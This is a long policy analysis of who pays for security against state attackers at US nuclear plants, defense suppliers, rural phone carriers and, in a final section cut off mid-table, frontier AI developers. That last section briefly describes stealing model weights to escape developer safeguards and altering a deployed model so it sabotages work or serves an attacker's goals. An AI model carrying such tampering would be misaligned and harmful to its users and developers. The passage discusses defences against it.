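In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the NRC may weigh the cost of additional safety, but not when it decides how much protection is adequate. The NRC later applied this distinction to the vehicle barriers of 1994 and the orders of 2003. The court also held that adequate protection does not have to remove every risk.

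The difference can decide whether a plant gets a particular defense. Suppose a barrier costs $50 million per site and would prevent an expected $30 million of harm. The NRC has to require it if the public would not be adequately protected without it. Otherwise, the barrier fails the cost test and owners do not have to build it.

The NRC justified the 2007 rule as necessary for adequate protection, so it could not consider cost in setting the design basis threat (DBT). Critics said it had considered cost anyway by basing the DBT on what a private force could "reasonably" be expected to stop, because that depends on how much the owner spends on guards and barriers.

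The NRC denied this and cited the law on weapons. Private guards could generally use only weapons available to civilians. The 2005 act allowed the NRC to authorize more advanced ones, but only the military and the police would have the most powerful. The agency thought it unreasonable to make owners defend against attackers whom they could defeat only with weapons their guards were not allowed to have.

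This argument is convincing for attacks that only a missile could stop. It does not explain a limit on the number of attackers an owner must defend against, because no weapons law prevents an owner from hiring twice as many guards. It also does not explain why an owner should not build a passive barrier, which needs no weapon. The weapons limit also depends on the decision to use private guards, and in Britain owners pay for public ones.

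The NRC also conceded that, after setting the DBT, it could compare the costs of different ways for owners to meet a particular requirement. It recorded these choices in the same secret documents that describe the attackers' weapons and other details about them, so outsiders cannot check that cost affected only the choice of methods and not the size of the threat.

### Airliners and the Ninth Circuit

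About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule asked the NRC to consider barriers against aircraft. Many people supported "beamhenge", a design in which steel beams and cables some distance from the important buildings would break up an airliner before it hit them. The Committee to Bridge the Gap had petitioned the NRC in 2004 to require it.

The NRC left air attacks out of the DBT. It said actively stopping an aircraft would take military weapons, such as ground-based missiles. A company would need time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and the missiles could harm people nearby. The agency relied on other parts of the government to prevent hijackings and protect the airspace.

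In February 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plant owners to plan how to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant. Owners could use equipment they already had or could readily get, which kept the cost down. Inspections in 2002 and 2003 and further studies showed that the plans differed considerably between plants, so the agency issued more guidance, inspected every plant in 2005 and ordered additional measures in June 2006.

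Public Citizen, the California group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and the state of New York challenged the decision in court, with support from California. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the NRC in July 2009. The judges could overturn the decision only if the NRC had acted unlawfully or without a rational explanation, so they did not have to decide whether leaving out aircraft was wise.

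Hall (2009), in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, wrote for the majority that the "reasonable" test was not new. The NRC had always asked whether a threat was credible and whether private guards could fight it. Guards can fight people who arrive in a truck or a boat, but an airliner is more like a missile, because the attackers die in the crash and leave nobody to fight. The only active defense is anti-aircraft weapons, which private guards do not have, so she thought the reasoning behind the enemy-of-the-state rule also applied to terrorists in aircraft.

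The judges accepted that the public had adequate protection without barriers, because federal agencies would prevent most attacks and the plans for limiting damage would probably prevent serious harm from the rest. The court quoted an earlier decision from New York that relying on other agencies to deal with a risk "is not equivalent to ignoring the risk". Hall added that aircraft are far fewer and much more closely regulated than trucks and boats, so the government could watch for them in a way that it could not watch every road and waterway.

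The challengers pointed out that the NRC had required passive barriers against trucks in 1994. The majority replied that the agency had added those as extra safety, after a cost test, and not because adequate protection required them. Owners might therefore still have to install barriers in future, but the public could not use the 1994 rule to demand them.

The majority found no evidence in the record that the NRC had considered cost. Hall answered the argument that only cost could limit the size of a guard force by saying that a private "standing army" at a plant might not be feasible. She did not explain what would make it infeasible apart from the expense of housing and paying the guards. She also reasoned that the NRC could lawfully have considered cost when it decided whether to add air attacks, because the public already had adequate protection.

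The decision's weak point is that the NRC first asked whether guards could fight an attacker and considered barriers only if they could. Guards cannot fight an airliner, so the agency did not have to ask in this rulemaking whether a barrier that works without guards would be worth building.

In a footnote, the majority narrowed the Siegel decision, which had let the AEC leave enemy attack out of its licensing decisions. The majority wrote that the NRC no longer had such broad freedom to ignore attacks and sabotage, because it had since created the DBT under the adequate protection standard and Congress had told it to consider particular threats. The government can still decide that a foreign attack is not the owner's responsibility, but it now has to explain how the public is protected.

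Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the NRC could use the "reasonable" test to divide responsibility between owners and the government, and that it could keep security information secret. He dissented on air attacks because he thought the agency had not explained its reasoning. The NRC claimed that its own studies showed a low likelihood of an aircraft both damaging a reactor core and releasing dangerous radioactivity. Thomas cited several studies in the record that suggested otherwise. According to one from 1982, even a light aircraft hitting a plant's control building could lead to a core meltdown. The NRC had not mentioned these studies, and it had not offered its own to the judges, even privately in redacted form.

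He also could not see why a truck bomb justified a barrier and an airliner did not. The studies he cited do not prove that the NRC was wrong about the danger, because some were decades old and, as the majority noted, the worst outcomes would require several safety systems to fail. His criticism of the NRC's reasoning is harder to dismiss, since an agency with newer and better studies could have explained why the older ones no longer applied. If his view had prevailed, the NRC would have had to reconsider the question, but it could still have decided not to require barriers.

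### Designing new reactors for a crash

While the case was pending, the NRC wrote a separate rule for new reactors, which it proposed in October 2007 and announced in final form on February 17, 2009. Applicants for new power reactors must assess whether their designs could avoid or limit the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant. The goal of the proposed version was protection that was practicable to build into the design and relied less on what operators did after the crash.

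The NRC did not add airliners to the design basis threat. It still called an airliner crash a beyond-design-basis event and held the federal government responsible for preventing one. It described the new features as a margin of safety far beyond what adequate protection required, which allowed it to consider their cost under the 1987 decision.

The companies that design new reactors pay the cost, which they can try to recover in the price. Thickening a wall or moving a cooling system is much cheaper on a drawing than in a finished plant, and a designer can spread the cost of the engineering work over every reactor of the same model. Owners of operating reactors did not have to rebuild them, and continued to rely on their plans for fires and explosions and on the government to prevent hijackings.

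## Cyber attacks, drones and the rewriting of US reactor security rules since 2009

In March 2009, weeks after announcing the aircraft rule for new designs, the NRC issued its first broad revision of the reactor security regulations in nearly 30 years. The revision required owners to protect their computers, a duty that can cover attacks by hackers who work for a foreign government. Since 2025 the agency has been loosening many of its security requirements under a presidential order, and a pending proposal would let some owners employ fewer guards.

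### The 2009 rule and the plant's computers

Most of the 2009 rule codified orders issued after September 11, which owners had already paid to comply with. The NRC (2009) also added requirements after reviewing security plans and watching mock attacks. Each plant needed two alarm stations with equivalent abilities, so that no single attack within the DBT could disable both. Cameras and alarms needed uninterruptible backup power.

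The cyber requirements are in a separate section, 10 CFR 73.54. Owners must protect the computers and networks that support the plant's safety, security and emergency functions, such as the controls of a cooling pump or the system that unlocks vital doors. They had 180 days from late May 2009 to submit a cyber plan for approval, and the approved plan became a condition of the license. The section doesn't cover ordinary office networks, from which a foreign intelligence service could steal useful documents such as turbine drawings.

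Owners must defend against cyber attacks "up to and including" the DBT, whoever launches them. If a foreign intelligence service tried to disable a plant's emergency generators, the obvious defenses would be to keep safety computers off the internet, control the use of memory sticks and screen technicians. These measures also stop criminals and angry former employees, so, as with armed guards, the enemy-of-the-state rule does not excuse the owner from paying for them.

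The limit of this duty is harder to define. The NRC had limited what guards must stop largely because private forces cannot lawfully own military weapons. No such law limits how strong a utility's network defenses may be, although the utility may not hack its attackers in return. The better argument for a limit is that an owner has little chance of detecting some state attacks. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. If a foreign service hid malicious code in a component during manufacture, an American utility might never find it. The published DBT does not make clear whether the utility would be required to find it.

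The NRC's pending proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), cites "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors" as a reason to relax the handling of safeguards information, the sensitive but unclassified details of how plants defend themselves. Staff could view this information on networked computers and discuss it over commercial encrypted lines, which would help companies that design new reactors. But a foreign intelligence service might steal a plant's defensive plans and keep them for use in a war.

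Owners pay for their cyber programs and recover the cost, where they can, through electricity rates. All operating plants have carried out their cyber plans. No owner has reported an incident under the NRC's dedicated cyber notification rule, but this is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because owners have used the general safety and security reporting channels instead. The agency now wants to drop that rule and cut about 19 percent of the controls in its cyber guidance. Applicants for new reactors could also choose a graded rule that requires less protection for a system if hacking it would do less harm.

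### Drones

A small drone can photograph guard posts or carry an explosive over a fence, and the guards can do little to stop it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down is a crime, and jamming its radio link is generally illegal too. A plant owner can legally watch for drones with cameras and radar, but using equipment that intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretap laws.

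Congress had allowed the NRC to authorize heavier weapons for guards, including machine guns, and the NRC finished its rule on them in 2023. The authority to carry a machine gun does not allow a guard to fire it at an aircraft.

In September 2019 several drones flew over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on two successive nights, and nobody publicly identified the operators. The NRC concluded that year that plants had no weakness drones could exploit to cause radiological sabotage. This is plausible for the reactor, which sits inside thick concrete. Transformers and other outdoor equipment are more exposed, though plants have emergency generators in case they lose outside power. But armies have learned much about drones since then. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front, so a state attacker no longer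 needs to get a bomber past American air defenses to strike a plant.

For years only the federal departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security could lawfully bring down a drone. The Energy Department could therefore bring down drones over its own weapons sites, but a utility could not do so over its reactors. Louisiana passed a law in 2025 letting trained police disable drones, although it was doubtful whether a state could authorize this without federal permission. That December, Congress extended the federal power to state and local police who complete federal training. It did not include private guards, so a trained sheriff's deputy may be able to stop a drone over a reactor while the plant's own guards may not.

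The NRC does not require reactor owners to buy drone detectors, and an owner that wants one pays for it. In July 2025 Congress provided $500 million to help state and local governments detect and track drones. Police near a plant might use some of it, but the money does not go to utilities.

The NRC can hardly add armed drones to the design basis threat while the law bars guards from attacking drones. Nets and stronger roofs over exposed equipment would need no change in the law, but the 2026 proposal requires neither. Its main change on drones is to reword the rule for reporting suspicious flights to the Federal Aviation Administration.

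### What Executive Order 14300 asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, ordering a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Section 5(g) required the agency to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The security proposal came out in June 2026, four months late. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists January 12, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule, so the old requirements remain in force.

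| | Current rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | The owner works out the number for its site |
| Outside police | Support the plant's own responders | May replace some or all of them |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Every year | Every three years |
| Design basis threat for sabotage | Set in 2007 | No change |

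NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past, according to an NRC press release (2026). That is a reasonable complaint about some rules, such as a fixed lighting level at a site whose cameras can see in the dark. But the threats have changed too, and the proposal adds no new weapon or method of attack to the DBT.

The most important change may be to what guards have to prevent. They must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Owners could instead choose to prevent a release of radiation above a reference dose, which is 25 rem over two hours for a person at the edge of the site. The NRC says existing plants would meet this standard by continuing to protect the core. But an owner that adopted it could rely on the containment to hold in the radiation after attackers had melted the fuel, which would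 remove a layer of protection. The highest possible dose to anyone near the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was below 0.1 rem, less than 1/250 of the reference dose.

To use the new standard, an owner would look for achievable target sets, which are combinations of equipment that attackers within the DBT could destroy, causing a release above the limit before anyone could prevent it. If there are none, even without guards, alarms or emergency action by staff, the owner would be exempt from most of the physical security rule but would still have to protect its computers and screen its employees. If safety depends on action by guards or operators, the owner could limit its security program to making sure they can take that action. This gives designers a good reason to build reactors that are hard to sabotage.

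The proposal would tighten security for nuclear fuel that is useful for making weapons, although it would loosen other rules. Owners of moderately enriched uranium, which many new designs use, would have to detect thieves sooner and delay them longer. The NRC last wrote requirements for this category in 1979. In February 2026 it abandoned three rulemakings that would have tightened security for spent fuel and a planned underground repository, partly because of the order, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). The timeline also includes a "sunset" rule on aircraft impact assessments, which suggests that the 2009 design requirement for new reactors may expire.

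### Fewer inspections and the savings

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a new security inspection program that uses about half the resources of the old one (NRC, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, 2026). Plant owners play a larger part in designing the mock attacks, but the agency still approves each scenario. Most of the changes were due to take effect on July 1, before the agency had finished the rule on guard numbers.

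In 2025 guards performed effectively in 30 of 33 mock attacks, marginally in one and ineffectively in two, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. This supports the NRC's view that plants have mature guard forces, but those guards trained under the existing rules and worked at plants with at least ten armed responders. The results do not show how a smaller force with half as many drills would perform.

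Inspectors can check whether a plant has ten responders more easily than they can judge whether six are enough, and the NRC would assess many of these changes through inspections after the owner had made them. The agency is also losing experienced staff, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more positions, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

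The NRC estimates that its proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily future savings are discounted. Nearly all of this would go to the industry. The lower figure is equivalent to about $45 million a year, or less than $500,000 for each of the 95 large reactors. If all of that came from cutting guards who cost $100,000 a year each, owners would cut fewer than five per reactor. Some of it comes from changes to drug testing and other rules that have little to do with guards. The savings therefore look small for such a far-reaching change to plant security, unless owners eventually cut more than the NRC expects.

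Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the proposal's aim is simply to save owners money. In the organization's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objected that police have other priorities, might arrive late and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. He also criticized the NRC for eliminating the security office it had set up after September 11. His organization warned that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely entirely on local police. This is unlikely at an existing plant in the near future because owners would first need the commissioners' approval. The proposal does not require this approval for replacing only some of the responders.

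### The exemption remains

The security proposal leaves the enemy-of-the-state rule, 10 CFR 50.13, as it was in 1967. On March 25, 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for new reactors that makes risk calculations central to security planning, according to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*. The agency's 2024 draft of Part 53 repeated the rule's exemption under the heading "Attacks and destructive acts". Even without that copy in Part 53, an applicant could cite 50.13 itself.

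### Who would replace the guards

If the analysis is right, a reactor needs nothing in place of its guards when no attacker within the design basis threat (DBT) could make it a danger to the public. At other plants, someone would have to replace the lost protection, and the proposal does not assign federal guards or fund police.

Suppose a plant keeps five armed responders on site and relies on the county for another five. Keeping five officers on duty around the clock takes about 25 people, because each post needs roughly five to cover all shifts and leave. At $120,000 each, that is $3 million a year. If the county hires them, county taxpayers take over a cost that the plant's owner or its electricity customers used to pay. The owner could agree to reimburse the county, or share a private response team with nearby plants, but then it would save much less. If the county only promises to send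 whoever is on patrol, nobody pays the $3 million, and people living near the plant bear the risk that help comes too late.

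## State hacking brings new costs for defense suppliers and phone carriers, 2010 to 2026

Defense suppliers, like reactor owners, have had to start protecting their computers from foreign governments. Their networks hold weapons data that hackers can copy remotely. Defense Department contracts require them to protect this data, and many small suppliers recover little of the cost. Congress, by contrast, promised to repay small phone carriers for removing Chinese equipment from their networks, but at first it provided less than half the money.

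### A theft from an unclassified network

In January and February 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into the network of a company that did research for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island. They took 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could fire. Ellen Nakashima and Paul Sonne reported the theft in the Washington Post that June, citing US officials who did not name the company.

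The files were on the company's unclassified network. The National Industrial Security Program, which governs cleared contractors, protects only information that the government has classified, so its vaults and clearances did not protect these files. Officials told the newspaper that the material might count as classified if combined.

Much military work has to happen on unclassified networks. Engineers send part drawings, test results and repair manuals to dozens of suppliers, and the work would be much slower if every recipient needed a clearance. But a foreign intelligence service that collects enough of these files can learn much of what the classified ones contain.

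The government calls the more sensitive of these files controlled unclassified information. They are not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard them. Agencies used more than 100 different markings for such information before a November 2010 presidential order created a single system, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A less sensitive category, federal contract information, covers most other nonpublic information that a company receives or produces under a government contract.

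### A contract clause and 110 requirements

The department's main tool is a 2013 clause in its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (DFARS), numbered 252.204-7012. It requires suppliers that handle controlled unclassified information to meet the 110 security requirements in SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include logins that need more than a password, records of who used which files, and prompt repair of known software flaws.

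The supplier must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and use only cloud services that meet a federal security baseline. It must impose the same duties on any subcontractor that handles the information, which can include a machine shop that has never dealt directly with the Pentagon.

Suppliers had until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 requirements, and the hackers got into the Navy contractor's network within weeks of that deadline. Officials did not say whether the company had complied.

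For years the department mostly relied on suppliers' own accounts of their security. Each supplier wrote a plan describing its security and, after a rule change in 2020, gave itself a score of up to 110. A supplier that scored below 110 had to list the work remaining, but the standard set no deadline for finishing it. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not consistently meeting the requirements. By October 2024 government assessors had checked 357 organizations, including the largest contractors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the number of companies in the defense industry at about 200,000, though many of them handle nothing sensitive.

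This arrangement penalized honest suppliers, because a rival that only claimed to have the required protection could underbid them.

### The three levels of CMMC

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the Defense Department to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which a company must show that it meets the required level before it can win a contract. The original version had five levels, which the department cut to three after companies complained about the program's cost and complexity.

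| Level | Information the supplier handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or, if the information is defense related, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

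Levels 1 and 2 added almost no new security requirements and mainly introduced checks on those already in suppliers' contracts. A supplier that meets at least 80 percent of the Level 2 requirements can receive a conditional status if the rule allows it to postpone the rest. It then has 180 days to meet them.

Level 3 is the one aimed at state attackers. It adds 24 of the 35 requirements in NIST SP 800-172, which was written to counter advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-funded hackers, most of whom work for governments. For example, a Level 3 supplier must monitor its network around the clock and search it for intruders who have already got in.

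The level depends on how sensitive the information is, but a state attacker may want information at any level. A Level 2 supplier can face the same foreign intelligence service as a Level 3 supplier, but the department does not require it to have defenses designed for that threat. Like the design basis threat for reactors, the levels limit what the company has to do. A hacker who steals information from enough Level 2 suppliers might also assemble a collection that the department would want a Level 3 supplier to guard.

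### What was in force by December 2026

The department planned to introduce the program over three years. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and required suppliers to assess themselves at Level 1 or 2. Outside assessments were to follow in November 2026, Level 3 in 2027 and full implementation in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

On July 13, 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to start, the Defense Department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, cites "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" as the reasons. Under a companion memo, contracting officers were to take outside assessments and Level 3 out of new solicitations. They were also to remove them from existing contracts at the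 next option period or administrative change, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog.

Phase 2 was still on hold when a House subcommittee held a hearing on November 18. As a result, by December 2026 suppliers were still checking their own compliance, and the department was no longer writing the only level designed to stop state attackers into contracts. Suppliers still had to meet the 110 requirements, and the government could inspect selected companies.

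The department gave a task force 60 days to review the program. Its members came from several Pentagon offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House, and the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish the group's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but the department had not restarted the program.

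### What the department thought it would cost

The department's analysis for the 2024 rule estimated costs separately for small and larger companies. Its figures for Level 2 and Level 3 assessments cover a three-year cycle, including a company's annual affirmations that it still complies.

| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Level 2 self-assessment | $37,000 | $49,000 |
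| Level 2 outside assessment | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3 government assessment, on top of Level 2 | $13,000 | $44,000 |
| Level 3 security measures | $2.7 million, plus $0.5 million in recurring costs | $21.1 million, plus $4.1 million in recurring costs |

An outside assessment costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes up a much larger share of the small company's revenue. A supplier with $2 million in yearly sales would spend about 5 percent of a year's revenue on a $105,000 assessment, while one with $200 million would spend about 0.06 percent on a $118,000 assessment.

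The estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 15 requirements at Level 1 and the 110 at Level 2, because suppliers already had a duty to meet them. The department counted security measures as a new expense only at Level 3. This is a fair way to measure what the new rule added, but it does not show what a supplier that has neglected its security must spend to pass.

Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told the subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is nearly twice the department's estimate and almost $40,000 per employee. Kelly Loeffler, who heads the Small Business Administration, said in a statement quoted by GovCon Wire that costs approached "as much as $600,000" and that the program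 affected more than 100,000 small businesses. Her figure is an upper limit with no breakdown, so it does not show what a typical company would pay.

### Who pays under the department's approach

The department offers no extra money for the 110 requirements because it considers suppliers already obliged to meet them. A supplier could have included the cost in its price when it signed a contract containing the clause. In a competitive market, though, few suppliers could have charged for protection that their rivals were neglecting and nobody was checking.

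When the Defense Department introduced CMMC, it described certification as an allowable, reimbursable cost. But it set up no separate fund, so a supplier could recover the cost only through its contracts.

Suppliers also hire and pay the outside assessors, whereas the government pays for the inspectors who visit cleared facilities. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, works for the department under a no-cost contract. Level 3 would be closer to the older system because government employees would do the checking.

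A large contractor with cost-reimbursement work can recover part of the assessor's fee through its indirect cost pool. A small supplier usually works at a fixed price, often for another contractor, and recovers the fee only if it can charge more for the next order.

Suppose a machine shop sells $5 million of parts a year, $1 million of it for defense at fixed prices, and spends $200,000 every three years on Level 2. To recover all of that, it would have to raise its defense prices by 6.7 percent. A rival with the same costs and $20 million a year in defense sales would need an increase of only 0.3 percent. If competition holds the shop to a 2 percent increase, it recovers $60,000 over the three years and loses $140,000. Its commercial customers have no reason to make up the difference. If the shop earns 8 percent on its defense work, the loss wipes out more than half of its three-year defense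 profit of $240,000, and its owners might reasonably give up defense work.

The clause that adjusts prices when the government changes security requirements would not help the shop, because it applies to classified contracts. The department conceded in the 2024 rule that both sides would have to negotiate and agree before CMMC could be added to an older contract, which gives a supplier a chance to ask for more money. But the department could make certification a condition of extending a contract.

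The government's shift toward fixed-price contracts will probably put more suppliers in the shop's position. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*, a September 2026 Pentagon memorandum left cost reimbursement as the exception for work other than research and development for major systems.

The department does provide some help in kind. The National Security Agency offers contractors free services that scan their internet connections, block known malicious sites and test their networks for weaknesses. GAO found that these services can partly meet some of the requirements, but only about 1,600 companies were using them in August 2025. Another free program, which gives small companies training and advice, had 21,535 participants.

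### Suppliers' objections and the replies

Small companies object mainly to the cost. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024) notes that the office raised their concerns with the Defense Department in comments on the draft rule. One reply is that their contracts already required this security, so a supplier facing a large bill to fix its security had been promising protection it did not provide. This is a good reply to a company that knowingly gave itself a false score, but it is less persuasive when the supplier could not tell which of its files needed protection.

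Witnesses at the November hearing complained that the government and its main contractors marked information inconsistently, so a supplier might have to secure a whole package of data because a small part of it was sensitive. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia manufacturer called Win-Tech, said that engineering drawings could not be redacted without removing details that a heat-treatment firm needs to do its work. If such firms cannot meet the requirements, the companies that rely on them may have nobody to send parts to.

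"The answer is not to lower the bar; the threat is real," Lattie told the subcommittee. He wanted the government to mark information more accurately, which he said the task force also considered the best way to reduce the number of companies that have to pay. He and another witness proposed shared online workspaces, where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own secure systems. The department's pilot of this approach had 75 participants as of July 2025. Shared workspaces would spread the fixed cost over many companies, but machinists may still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

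The department also argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work. It cited reports from the Small Business Administration but did not say in its announcement how many companies had left. Four months earlier, GAO had described their departure as a risk that the department had not properly studied. Most suppliers did not yet have to pay for an outside assessment, although some had started preparing for one. If many do leave, the government will probably pay higher prices because fewer companies will bid.

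GAO also worried about a shortage of assessors. The department expected assessors to complete 135 certifications in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. Only 92 assessment companies were authorized in December 2025, so each would have had to complete nearly one certification a week by the fourth year. A shortage would raise the fees that suppliers pay.

In its response to the review, the Cyber AB defended outside assessment and called the program's reliance on private industry "the converse of bureaucracy". It supported cutting unnecessary cost and paperwork. The Cyber AB administers the system and so has an interest in keeping it, but it is right that self-assessment had been tried for years and had not worked well.

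Companies sent the department more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The pause saved many of them money, which probably helps explain their support. Other evidence suggests that the pause has had a limited effect. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported on a survey by Redspin, a company that performs CMMC assessments, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. Companies that had already invested in certification may have been more likely to answer an assessor's survey.

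Suppliers that overstate their security can still face serious legal trouble. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly bill the government on false terms. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations that the companies lacked required security plans and controls and submitted inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege any particular hack. Such cases give suppliers a reason to be honest, but they come late. The allegations went back to January 2018, and a foreign intelligence service could have copied a great deal by the time of the settlement.

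### Repaying carriers for Huawei and ZTE equipment

Many small carriers, especially in rural areas, had built their networks with inexpensive equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment to listen to calls or shut networks down. It worked well, so carriers had no commercial reason to replace it.

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, set up a program to repay smaller carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, runs it. These carriers have few government contracts, so they could not have relied on them to recover the costs.

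Carriers had a stronger claim to repayment than defense suppliers, which accept their security duties when they sign a contract. The carriers had bought their equipment legally, and the government decided afterward that it was too dangerous to keep. But the House intelligence committee had publicly warned American companies about Huawei and ZTE in 2012. A carrier that bought from them after that saved money by taking a known risk. The program then offered it a new network but gave nothing to a neighboring carrier that had paid more for European equipment.

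Congress set the program's budget before anyone knew the cost. In September 2020 the FCC reported carriers' early estimates, which totaled about $1.8 billion, including $1.6 billion for carriers likely to qualify. That December Congress appropriated $1.9 billion, enough to cover those estimates, but the same law raised the program's size limit from 2 million customers per carrier to 10 million. Carriers then applied for about $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion.

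The promise was full repayment of reasonable costs, but the FCC could not spend more than Congress had given it. Its ability to pay therefore depended on how much the carriers claimed:

| Total claims | Appropriation | Share the money could cover |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion, the early estimate for likely participants | $1.9 billion | 100 percent |
| $4.98 billion, the approved estimates | $1.9 billion | 38 percent |
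| $5.6 billion, the original requests | $1.9 billion | 34 percent |

The law gave priority to carriers with no more than 2 million customers, and the FCC could offer them about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. Larger carriers got nothing from the first appropriation. Under this system, each additional claim reduces what other carriers receive, even if the FCC has approved all the claims as reasonable.

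A small carrier with $10 million in approved costs could expect $3.95 million in reimbursement and had to cover the other $6.05 million itself. It still had to remove all of the Chinese equipment, normally within a year of receiving its first payment. A rural carrier with a few thousand customers can't easily borrow $6 million or recover it through phone bills. Partial funding also doesn't bring a proportional share of the security, because a network that still has some Huawei equipment may still be open to spying. In May 2024 the FCC told Congress that nearly 40 percent of the participating carriers could not finish without more money.

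In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, passed in December 2024, Congress raised the program's limit to $4.98 billion and let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid by auctioning radio spectrum. Taxpayers still bear the cost, because the auction money would otherwise have been available for something else.

The new limit matched the total of the cost estimates the FCC had approved in 2022. Carriers had waited 29 months for the rest of the money, and many had put off work they could not afford. Even with the extra money, the FCC was still granting six-month extensions during 2025 to carriers that had not finished. The limit also does not rise with prices. If a job the FCC approved at $10 million now costs $11.5 million, the carrier has to pay the other $1.5 million itself or ask Congress for more.

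## Who pays for security at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers pay for nearly all of their own security. No fund reimburses them as one did phone carriers, and their written commitments mostly don't promise to stop a state attacker. The government provides some testing, advice and intelligence, and several research organizations want it to pay much more of the cost.

### Why weights are a target

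Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the result is a file that someone can copy. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a model with a trillion weights would take only a few terabytes. That fits on a portable drive. A foreign government would still need chips to run a stolen model, but it could skip the training and much of the research behind it.

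Stealing a model becomes more attractive as training gets more expensive. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant reportedly cost around $1 billion, and in 2025 Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A theft as expensive as Stuxnet would then cost less than training the model again.

Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access through its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts, but it can't control a copy in someone else's data center. In a 2025 blog post, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them to its own ends. The post cited no test of any company's defenses, but the companies' own policies give little reason to doubt the warning.

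A state attacker might also alter a finished model and leave it in place. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worries that attackers could do this to sabotage the model's work or make it serve their own goals. It has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights gave the industry a common scale. Each level describes the attacker that a developer's defenses would probably stop.

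| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
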